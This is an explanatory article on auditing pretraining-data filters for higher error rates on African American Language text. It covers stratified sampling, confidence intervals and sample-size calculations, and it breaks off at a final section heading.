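# Stratified and oversampled audits for detecting dialect-correlated classifier error in text corpora

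## What does it mean for a filter's errors to depend on dialect?

Large language models learn from corpora, collections of hundreds of millions of documents or more, most of them web pages. Developers pass the text they gather through filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine whether a document stays in the corpus. Filters make mistakes, and a filter may make more of them on one community's writing than on other writing, in which case the model trains on less of that community's writing than it should. The community may share a dialect or a political viewpoint.

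An audit measures such mistakes by having people read a sample of documents and judge what the filter should have done with each. Reading is slow and costly, and a random sample of affordable size contains almost no documents from a small community. An established remedy from survey statistics is to divide the corpus into parts, called strata, sample more heavily from those where the community's writing is likely to be, and correct the results for the uneven sampling. Before sampling, the auditor has to decide what to measure, and published work on dialect and filters has measured several different things. Much of it concerns African American Language (AAL), the language variety that many, but not all, African Americans use. Some researchers call it African American English.

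### How filters build a corpus

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the steps used to build FineWeb, a large open corpus: filtering web addresses, extracting the page text, identifying the language, applying several sets of rules about repetition and surface quality, and removing near-duplicates. Of the raw pages that passed language identification, 33.2% survived the FineWeb steps and 46.8% survived those of C4, an older corpus. Language identification discards far more. In the Common Crawl pipeline that *FLUX* (2026) describes, language identification dropped 156 million documents, the main set of quality rules dropped another 12.6 million, and 37.9 million remained at the end. Most of the removals by language identification are presumably right, since most of the web is not in English.

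Dialect can cause errors in several kinds of filter. A language filter drops a text if its estimated probability of being English falls below a threshold. A toxicity filter is either a list of forbidden words or a classifier trained on comments that people labelled as abusive. A quality filter scores how closely a text resembles a reference collection, often Wikipedia, or uses a language model to rate it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that filtering removes text in minority dialects because language identification is unreliable on them and because a filter fitted to Wikipedia keeps text that resembles Wikipedia.

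Outsiders can check only some of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. They also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Each of the three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions in every group compared, while a quality filter built on a web reference collection removed between 33% and 45%. Quality filters may therefore remove much more than toxicity filters do, but toxicity filters are still the easier place to begin an audit, because people can at least say what would count as an error.

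### The four outcomes of a decision

Auditors identify a filter's errors by comparing its decisions with gold labels, which are human judgements of whether each document should have been removed. They treat these labels as correct, although people also make errors, and those errors may also depend on dialect. "Positive" here means "removed", so a false positive is an acceptable document that the filter removed.

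| Gold label | Filter removes the document | Filter keeps the document |
|---|---|---|
| Should be removed | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Acceptable | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Two error rates follow, and the auditor computes each of them separately for the community and for the rest of the corpus:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable documents that the filter removes.
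- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of unacceptable documents that the filter keeps.

A filter's errors depend on dialect when its false positive rate or false negative rate differs between the dialect community and everyone else. Calculating either rate requires labelled documents, because the gold labels determine its denominator.

Reporting only the false-positive rate or only the false-negative rate can mislead. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a keyword lexicon over hate-speech test cases in eleven languages (two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems). In romanised Hindi the lexicon matched nothing, so it flagged none of the harmless cases, which would look ideal on its own, but it also missed every case of implicit hate.

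*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measures how filter errors vary by dialect in image generation. It takes 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and uses a language model to rewrite each one in five dialects. A rewritten prompt keeps the label of its original, so each filter decision can be marked right or wrong. One open-source filter blocked 15.58% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.37% of the same prompts in AAL. Its false negative rate fell from about 28% to 12%, because it also blocked more of the harmful prompts in AAL. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, missed 3.1 percentage points more of the harmful prompts when they were in AAL. These figures are error rates in the proper sense, but they should not be applied to web corpora, because prompts are short and a machine wrote the dialect.

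### Differences in removal

Audits of training corpora have mostly reported how much text a filter removes from each dialect, rather than its error rates. The best-known result comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4. C4's makers had deleted every document that contained any word from a blocklist of "bad" words. The paper used a statistical model of dialect to sort the documents by their most probable variety of English, and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of those classed as AAL and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Document counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) for C4 before and after the blocklist imply a similar loss of AAL text, about 37%.

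That is a difference in removal rates. It takes no human labels, only the filter's decisions and a guess at the dialect of each document, and so anyone with the unfiltered text can compute it for the whole corpus. But a removal rate mixes the filter's errors with the make-up of the text. If *b* is the share of a community's documents that really should go, then

removal rate = *b* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate.

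A filter can remove more of a community's documents because it misclassifies them or because more of them meet its definition of what to remove. The invented figures below show how either cause could produce the C4 result.

| | Should be removed (*b*) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 4.2% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| AAL, if the filter errs equally | 51% | 3% | 20% | 42% |
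| AAL, if the text is equally acceptable | 4.2% | 40% | 20% | 42% |

In the second row, the filter treats the dialects identically, while in the third it removes two of every five acceptable AAL documents. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the removal rates.

C4 probably lies between these two cases. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that the largely sexual groups held only 31%, while others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist evidently caught a good deal of harmless text, but this finding doesn't compare dialects. Deas and colleagues asked AAL speakers about AAL texts that had survived the blocklist, and the annotators judged 28.9% of them inappropriate for a language model to generate. The annotators agreed only slightly on this question, and nobody asked it about White-aligned texts. Still, it would be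 rash to assume that *b* is equally small for both groups of web documents. An error difference in C4 is likely, but its size is unknown.

Human labels are not enough if they cover only the removed documents. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two annotators judge 500 sentences from Common Crawl, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that pretraining filters flagged. This is the share of removals that were wrong, FP / (FP + TP), which can be large even when the false positive rate is small. In the first row of the table above, 46% of the removals are wrong although the filter removes only 3% of acceptable documents. The sample also deliberately overrepresented sentences on which the filters and a second set of safety systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure does not apply to the filters' removals in general.

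The same study compared groups, but by flag rates. Among sentences flagged by at least one of its four filters, a sexual-vocabulary blocklist accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. This is again a difference in removal, and it concerns whom a text mentions, whereas a dialect audit compares texts by how they are written.

### Differences in score

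Most classifiers produce a score and then convert it into a decision, and some studies examine only the score. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of Common Crawl text. They took every document that a dialect classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, and drew an equal number that it rated as White-aligned with the same confidence. Because the filters use different scales, they standardised each filter's scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a better chance of being kept, and compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, scored the AAL texts lower. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia as the example of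 good text.

The kind of AAL also mattered. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters gave better scores to transcripts of spoken AAL than to either hip-hop lyrics or tweets, and 12 gave better scores to the tweets than to the lyrics. A filter's average score for "AAL" therefore depends partly on where the text comes from. Length may also have affected the first test, because the White-aligned documents were about 50% longer than the AAL ones.

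A score difference is less direct evidence of error than a removal rate. The experiment had no gold labels, so a lower score may be deserved. It also applied no thresholds, and a filter acts only when a score crosses its threshold. If a filter removes documents that score above 0.5 for toxicity, a rise in one community's average from 0.05 to 0.15 may lead to no removals, while a much smaller rise among documents already near 0.5 may lead to many. Average scores and error rates can also move in opposite directions. When Kim and colleagues rewrote harmless prompts in Chicano English, the average danger score from a filter called LatentGuard rose, but its false positive rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

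Differences in classifier scores are more informative when every example has the same gold label. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang in use, all of which annotators had judged harmless. Hate-speech detectors still rated slang from African-American and Latine communities as more toxic than other slang. Because all the examples were labeled harmless, a greater share of harmful writing cannot explain the gap. The number of these sentences that a corpus filter would discard depends on its threshold.

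Scores and removal rates are still useful. They are easy to compute, they cover the entire corpus, and a large gap in either is a good reason to collect labels. But only a difference in error rates shows that the filter is wrong more often about one community.

### Why the audit must start from the unfiltered text

The sampling frame is the full list of documents from which the auditor draws the sample. The released corpus is often free to download, but it contains only documents that the filter kept, so it lacks both the false positives and the true positives. An auditor who samples from it can estimate what share of the kept documents should have been removed (the 28.9% that Deas and colleagues report for AAL texts in C4 is a figure of this type). The auditor cannot compute the false positive rate or the false negative rate, however many of these documents they label, because each rate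 requires a count of removed documents.

Dodge and colleagues could study the blocklist only because they had several versions of C4, which they then published. The corpus had 1.1 billion English documents before cleaning, 395 million after every step except the blocklist, and 365 million in the final version, so the blocklist removed 30 million. They argued that anyone who documents a web corpus should also describe what was left out. A few developers now make this easy. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus whose developers released the 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores as a separate subset alongside the 372 million in the main one. Combining the two subsets restores the full sampling frame for the toxicity step, but the documents that earlier steps discarded are still missing.

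That last point matters because a filter receives only the documents that earlier filters let through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gives an extreme case involving Iocaine, a program that feeds generated junk to web crawlers. In the pipeline for the DCLM-baseline corpus, language identification and simple rules removed all of Iocaine's output before it reached the final quality classifier, which would have kept 89.7% of it. Dialect could produce the same effect. If a language filter has already dropped the documents richest in AAL features, the toxicity filter after it will look less harsh on AAL than it would on the raw crawl. An auditor should therefore sample from the documents that reach a filter to measure its error rates within the pipeline, and from the text before the first step to measure the errors of the whole pipeline.

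### An example to work with

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a toxicity filter errs more often on AAL than on other text in an English web corpus. The auditor holds the documents as they stood just before the filter ran, together with the filter's decision on each. No one has marked which documents are in AAL, so the auditor runs a screener, a cheap and imperfect test that guesses. It flags 0.08% of the documents. Of the flagged documents, 40% really are in AAL, and so are 0.02% of the rest. The case is invented, but the first two figures are close to what Deas and colleagues found in C4. The 0.02% is an assumption. For every million documents, the numbers come to this:

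| | Documents | Of which in AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screener | 800 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 999,200 | about 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 520 |

The prevalence of AAL (its share of the documents) is thus about 0.052%, and nearly two in five AAL documents are in the huge unflagged part. The auditor can compute removal rates for flagged and unflagged text right away at no cost, but must pay people to read documents to find the false positive and false negative rates for AAL and for all other text.

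## Why does a simple random sample contain so little text from a small community?

In a simple random sample, every document in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. A community that is rare in the corpus is therefore, on average, just as rare in the sample. If *n* is the number of documents drawn and *p* is the community's prevalence, then

expected number of community texts = *n* × *p*.

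At a prevalence of 0.07%, a sample of 1,000 documents contains 0.7 community texts on average. If *p* is the prevalence, each draw misses the community with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* draws miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Here that chance is 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.496, so about half of all 1,000-document samples contain no text from the community.

In the example corpus, only 0.052% of documents are in AAL, so a simple random sample of 1,000 documents has a 59% chance of containing none. The auditor has to draw about 5,800 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

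### How rare AAL is in real corpora

Deas and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over 12 open corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most probable variety. For some of these corpora, the table gives the share they report, the number of such documents expected in a random sample of 10,000, and the sample size that would yield 100 on average.

| Corpus | Share flagged as AAL | Expected in 10,000 documents | Documents needed for 100 |
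|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 18 | 56,000 |
| C4 before the blocklist | 0.11% | 11 | 91,000 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 7 | 143,000 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 0.7 | 1.4 million |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 0.09 | 11 million |

RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. The shares are approximate. The paper's own document counts give 0.077% for C4 and 0.39% for RedPajama-v2. At 0.39%, a sample of about 26,000 documents would be enough.

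These counts also differ from true prevalences because they come from a screening classifier, which flags some texts that are not in AAL (annotators found AAL features in fewer than half of the flagged C4 texts they read) and misses others that are. In the example corpus, 125,000 random documents would contain 100 flagged texts, but only 40 of those would be in AAL. The sample would also contain about 25 AAL texts that the screener missed. To expect 100 texts in AAL, the auditor needs about 192,000 documents.

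Someone has to read all 192,000 documents, because nobody knows in advance which ones are in AAL. Deas and colleagues paid their annotators $22.50 an hour. At that wage, and assuming two minutes per document, the reading would take 6,400 hours and cost $144,000. Their three annotators judged 1,054 texts, all of which the classifier had flagged. A simple random sample of that size from the example corpus would contain 0.5 AAL texts on average.

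### From AAL texts to errors

Each error rate uses only some of the AAL texts in the sample. Suppose the auditor reviews 20,000 random documents, and 30% of AAL documents in this corpus should be removed. The sample will contain about 10 AAL texts on average, and usually between 5 and 17. With 10, the auditor would estimate the false positive rate from about seven acceptable texts and the false negative rate from the other three or so.

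The estimate then depends on how many of the seven AAL documents the filter removed. If the filter's true false positive rate on AAL is 10%, it removes 0.7 of them on average, but the auditor can only observe 0%, 14%, 29% and so on, because each document moves the estimate by 14 percentage points. The same sample of 20,000 documents includes about 19,000 acceptable texts that are not in AAL, enough to estimate a false positive rate of 3% to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

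With only seven AAL texts in a sample, an audit can miss a real difference in error rates or find one that doesn't exist. Suppose the filter wrongly removes 10% of acceptable AAL text and 3% of other acceptable text. In 48% of samples, it will have wrongly removed none of the seven AAL texts, and it will appear to make fewer errors on AAL than on other text. Now suppose the true rate is 3% for both. In 19% of samples, the filter will have wrongly removed at least one of the seven, giving an observed rate for AAL of 14% or more, nearly five times the rate for other text. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, attributes many false alarms about small groups to comparing single estimates with a fixed threshold and ignoring their uncertainty.

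### What seven texts can support

Analysts usually express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of samples. The method's coverage is the share of samples in which it actually does. Several methods exist for proportions, and they give very different intervals with seven texts.

Let *m* be the number of acceptable AAL texts and *r* the share of them that the filter removed. The textbook method, often called the normal or Wald interval, is

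*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Its weakness is that it uses the observed rate, *r*, in place of the true one. When the filter has removed none of the texts, *r* and the standard error are both zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate *t*. It includes every *t* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, that is, for which |*r* − *t*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *t*, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

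(*r* + 1.92/*m* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m* + 0.96/*m*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*m*).

The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which a count that high or higher would have the same probability. (If the count is zero, the lower end is zero.)

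| Wrongly removed, out of 7 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 35% | 0% to 41% |
| 1 | −12% to 40% | 3% to 51% | 0.4% to 58% |
| 2 | −5% to 62% | 8% to 64% | 4% to 71% |

The normal interval has zero width in the first row and includes negative rates in the other two. If the true rate is 10%, the normal interval from seven texts contains it only 52% of the time, mainly because the interval fails whenever the count is zero. The Wilson interval contains it 97% of the time and the exact interval 99.7%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its interval is wider than necessary.

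When errors are rare, a larger sample does not reliably make the normal interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that for a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage is 94.5% at a sample size of 591 but 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from the samples with exactly one error, about 15% of the total, for which the interval extends just past 0.5% with 591 texts but stops just short of it with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that behaves very similarly.

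Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) came to much the same conclusion about testing language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, while the Wilson interval performed well at every size. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, also did poorly. For example, resampling seven texts with no removals can only produce more sets with no removals.

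Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data with 15 to 100 items. The paper's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In the example corpus, an auditor would need about 41,000 random documents to expect 15 acceptable AAL texts.

Even seven AAL texts can provide some evidence of a difference. If the filter wrongly removed 3% of both AAL and other text, it would remove two or more of the seven AAL texts less than 2% of the time, so two removals would suggest that its error rate on AAL text is higher. But the Wilson interval for that rate would run from 8% to 64%, so the problem could be anywhere from moderate to severe.

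Some groups are so small that no result could show a statistically significant disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power zone". Its examples use rates of unfavourable decisions rather than error rates. If half of all people receive an unfavourable decision, at least nine members of a group of 10 must receive one to show that the group is at a disadvantage. If 90% of all people receive one, even a group whose members all receive one must have at least 35 members to show this.

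### When the auditor finds no errors

With a small sample and a fairly accurate filter, the most likely count of wrong removals is often zero. This doesn't mean that the error rate is zero, but it does set a limit on how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is *t*, the chance of seeing no errors in *m* texts is (1 − *t*)ᵐ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

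(1 − *t*)ᵐ = 0.05, so *m* × ln(1 − *t*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *t*, ln(1 − *t*) is close to −*t*, and therefore *t* ≈ 3/*m*. This is the rule of three. (The 5,800 documents needed for a good chance of one AAL text come from the same calculation, as 3 divided by the prevalence.)

The rule is common in drug safety, where researchers must estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does not cause the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* extends it to subgroups by age and gender, where *m* is the size of the subgroup, not the whole trial. Likewise, a dialect auditor who has read 20,000 documents and found no wrong removals among seven acceptable AAL texts must divide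 3 by 7, not by 20,000.

That gives 43%. The approximation is rough with so few texts, and solving the equation exactly gives 35%. The exact interval in the table above reaches 41% because it allows only 2.5% in each tail. The filter could therefore be wrongly removing a third of acceptable AAL text even if the auditor has seen no cases of it.

To support a claim that the false positive rate on AAL is below 3%, the auditor would need 100 acceptable AAL texts with no wrong removals among them. Finding that many in the example corpus would take about 275,000 random documents. A claim of less than 1% would take three times as many, and a single wrong removal among the AAL texts would leave that claim unsupported.

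### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Developers often describe a filter by its overall accuracy, the share of all documents on which its decision is right. Such a figure can rest on a large random sample and be quite precise. But it is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × accuracy on other text + *p* × accuracy on the community's text.

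Suppose the example filter correctly classifies 97% of the documents not in AAL. The table compares three levels of accuracy on AAL, per million documents.

| Accuracy on AAL | Errors on AAL text | Errors on other text | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 16 | 29,984 | 97.00% |
| 50% | 260 | 29,984 | 96.98% |
| 0% | 520 | 29,984 | 96.95% |

Misclassifying every AAL document would lower a filter's overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000 labelled documents, the margin of error is about 0.33 points, more than six times as large. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take roughly 450,000 labels, and the auditor still could not tell whether a shortfall came from AAL or from slightly more errors on everything else.

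Ferrara notes that an algorithm can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate systematically against a subpopulation. For a group this small, the average gives almost no information about accuracy within the group. An overall accuracy of 97% is compatible with any accuracy on AAL from 0% to 100%.

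## How many texts from each community does an audit need?

An audit usually needs a few hundred to a few thousand acceptable texts from the community to detect a difference of a few percentage points in error rates. The number depends on four choices the auditor makes before drawing the sample.

### What the auditor decides first

The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that the filter has the same false positive rate on AAL as on other text. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the rates are equal, and most researchers set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists. The usual target is 80%, so one audit in five would miss such a difference.

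The remaining choice is the smallest difference worth detecting. It affects the sample size most, and there is no convention for it. It should depend on how much harm the difference would cause. For example, a difference of 5 percentage points means the filter wrongly removes 50 more of every 1,000 acceptable AAL documents than it would at the other text's rate.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, also let the auditor set a tolerance, so that the test checks whether the gap exceeds, say, 2 points instead of zero. They suggest basing the tolerance on the unfairness of the previous system. Their test is one-sided, so it can detect only worse treatment of the group the auditor already believes is disadvantaged. Yet their sample-size formula uses 1.96, the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level, instead of the one-sided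 cut-off of 1.645. This makes their samples about 27% larger than a one-sided test requires. A dialect audit should normally be two-sided anyway, because a filter can also be more lenient on AAL.

### The sample-size formula

Let *f*₁ be the true false positive rate on other text and *f*₂ the rate on AAL, and suppose the auditor has *m*₁ and *m*₂ acceptable texts of each kind. The filter either removes an acceptable text or keeps it, so a single text has variance *f*(1 − *f*), and a rate estimated from *m* texts has variance *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

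SE = √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)/*m*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)/*m*₂).

The auditor declares a difference if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 × SE in either direction. When the true rates are equal, this happens in about 5% of audits. When they differ by *d*, the observed gaps follow a roughly normal distribution centred on *d*. In any normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. Power is therefore 80% when that point falls exactly on the cut-off:

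*d* − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so *d* = 2.80 × SE.

Squaring both sides and giving each group the same number of texts, *m*, leads to

*m* = 7.85 × (*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)) / *d*².

For 90% power, the 7.85 in the formula becomes 10.5, so the audit needs a third more texts. If the audit allows a tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from *d* before squaring. The formula assumes a simple random sample within each group, so if the sampling is uneven, the auditor must multiply the result by the design effect.

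### A worked case

Suppose the filter wrongly removes 5% of acceptable text in general and 10% of acceptable AAL text. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.09, and *d*² is 0.0025, so the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432 acceptable texts from each group. A common variant of the formula pools the two rates when calculating the cut-off. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses this variant to compare repeat surgery rates of 5% and 10% after ankle fractures, and gets 433 patients per group.

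Equal groups are slightly less efficient than the best split. Adding one text to a group lowers the variance of the difference by about *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*². At the best split, this reduction is the same in both groups, so each group's size is proportional to √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and it also applies to dividing a budget among strata. Here it gives 488 AAL texts and 354 others, 842 in total. That saves only 22 texts and requires more AAL texts, which are hard to find.

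Labeling extra comparison texts instead is usually better, because they are plentiful. With 2,000 of them, 306 AAL texts are enough. With an unlimited number, the first term under the square root disappears, but the auditor still needs about 283 AAL texts. This figure is somewhat cautious, since an exact binomial test would need a little over 200 if the comparison rate were known to be exactly 5%.

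Detecting smaller differences requires much larger samples because *d* is squared. The table repeats the calculation for rates of 6% and 8%. Its last row gives the size of the simple random sample needed to obtain enough AAL text, assuming that 0.07% of documents are in AAL (the share that the dialect classifier flagged in C4) and that all of those documents are acceptable.

| | 5% against 10% | 6% against 8% |
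|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 432 in each | 2,551 in each |
| Variance-minimising split (other text, AAL) | 354 and 488 | 2,371 and 2,709 |
| AAL texts needed with unlimited other text | 283 | 1,445 |
| Random documents needed to find them | 404,000 | 2.1 million |

In the example corpus, where AAL is rarer and the auditor expects 30% of it to deserve removal, the figures in the last row rise to about 777,000 and 4 million documents. At the wage and reading speed assumed earlier, reading 777,000 documents would cost about $580,000. Nearly all of the cost of a random sample comes from finding the community's texts, because if someone supplied the AAL texts, the auditor could read enough for the 842-text design for about $800.

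### Why error rates need more texts than removal rates

Every text from a community counts towards its removal rate. Of *n* texts, only about (1 − *b*)*n* count towards the false positive rate and *bn* towards the false negative rate, where *b* is again the share that should be removed. The variances of the estimates follow directly:

| Measure | Variance with *n* texts from the community |
|---|---|
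| Removal rate, *R* | *R*(1 − *R*) / *n* |
| False positive rate, *f* | *f*(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *b*)*n*) |
| False negative rate, *g* | *g*(1 − *g*) / (*bn*) |
| Share of removals that are wrong, *w* | *w*(1 − *w*) / (*Rn*) |

Singh and colleagues give equivalent expressions for the first three. In their table, the expression for precision (the share of removals that are correct) has the true positive rate in the numerator where precision should be, and the row for kept items has a similar error. Both look like misprints, so auditors should not copy them.

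One example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The share predicted to be high earners differed by 9 percentage points between white and Black people, and detecting this gap takes 855 people. The true positive rate differed by 11 points. Detecting this larger gap takes more people, 1,379, because only actual high earners count towards the rate.

Estimating an error rate does not always take a larger sample than estimating a removal rate. A false positive rate near 10% has a much smaller numerator in the sample-size formula than a removal rate near 42%, and this can outweigh the loss of texts that don't count toward the false positive rate. But removal rates need no labels, so a large sample for them takes almost no extra work.

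Comparing false negative rates can require even more texts. To distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%, the auditor needs 291 texts per group that should be removed. If 30% of AAL texts should be removed, the auditor has to read about 970 of them to find that many. If only 5% of other texts should be, the auditor has to read about 5,800 of those, so the larger group needs the larger sample.

### The smallest difference an audit can detect

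Often the number of texts is fixed, by the budget or by what a search has turned up. The auditor can then turn the formula round and calculate the smallest difference that the audit would detect with 80% power:

*d* = 2.80 × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)/*m*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)/*m*₂).

Because *f*₂ equals *f*₁ + *d*, the unknown appears on both sides, and finding it means solving a quadratic equation. The values below assume a 5% false positive rate on other text and an unlimited supply of that text.

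| Acceptable AAL texts | Power to detect 5% against 10% | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 16 points |
| 100 | 38% | 10 points |
| 200 | 65% | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 96% | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 2.3 points |

Many audits instead include any group above a conventional minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how numerical precision affects fairness audits, calculates error rates for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases, and warns that the smallest groups' rates rest on few records. Thirty is a common rule of thumb for when a normal approximation becomes tolerable, but it has little to do with statistical power. With 30 acceptable AAL texts, an audit can detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more.

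### Are existing test sets large enough?

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) calculates how large a test set must be to show that a language system is biased. Suppose a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to is 5 points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. The test set would need 11,903 sentences before a 95% interval around that gap excluded zero. WinoBias, then the largest test set for this purpose, had 3,160 sentences, enough to show only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

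That requirement is stricter than necessary because it relies on Bernstein's inequality, which guarantees the interval's coverage at any sample size, and assumes the largest possible variance. The resulting intervals are so wide that in Ethayarajh's trial they contained the true value every time, even with 100 examples. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 3,130 sentences under the formula derived earlier, assuming accuracies near 50% (the worst case). WinoBias is just large enough, but much smaller test sets would still miss gaps of this size.

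A more recent audit had far fewer patients per group than its own standard required. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing pipeline for clinical risk models on simulated patients, covering 16 diseases. They grouped the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income and race, and by three combinations of these. For each characteristic, they measured the largest gap between groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate. They stated that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of their 78 groups was that large; the median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black uninsured patients, had 30.

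The figure of 8,000 is doubtful because the power table behind it is inconsistent. For groups of 8,000, the table lists 73% power to detect a 5-point gap and a smallest detectable gap of 1.6 points. A test that detects 1.6 points with 80% power would almost never miss 5 points. The two columns seem to use different denominators. The detectable gaps fit a calculation on every patient in the group, with rates of about 16%. The power values fit a calculation on about a sixth of the patients, with rates near 50%, as if that column counted only those who had the disease. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 840 patients per group on the first basis and about 9,500 on the second. The conclusion holds for most of the audit either way, since 54 of the 78 groups had fewer than 500 patients.

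Roy and colleagues also calculated the smallest detectable gap for each characteristic, using only the patients with the disease in that characteristic's smallest group. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so they did not conclude that age was free of disparity. This second measure is rough too. It implies that 12 of the 15 characteristics had too few patients to detect the gaps observed, yet seven of those 12 showed significant disparities for all 16 diseases. The significance test probably had more data, since it pooled three simulated populations and also used false positive rates, which are calculated from patients without the disease.

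### Tests for very small groups

The sample-size formula relies on the normal approximation, which fails when a group has very few errors. In their work on size-adaptive testing, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues choose the test according to the counts. They sort the data into four cells, by group and by decision, and use the normal test if every cell has at least 30 cases. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible divisions among the cells as equally likely and updates this with the observed counts. They then draw many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and take the middle 95% of their differences. The auditor declares a difference if that range excludes zero.

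The choice of test matters most for very small groups. One group in the census data had only two members in the test sample. The normal and bootstrap intervals for its difference from everyone else both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For a group of 1,522, the normal and Bayesian intervals were nearly the same. Lowering the normal test's minimum from 30 cases per cell to one raised the number of significant results across all groups and data splits from 1,097 to 1,159.

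The method was developed for decision rates, but it also works for false positive rates if the auditor counts only acceptable texts. At a 10% error rate, the plan with 283 AAL texts would then produce about 28 wrong removals, just under the threshold. The Bayesian test protects against false precision in such cases, but it cannot make up for having too few texts.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of equal treatment

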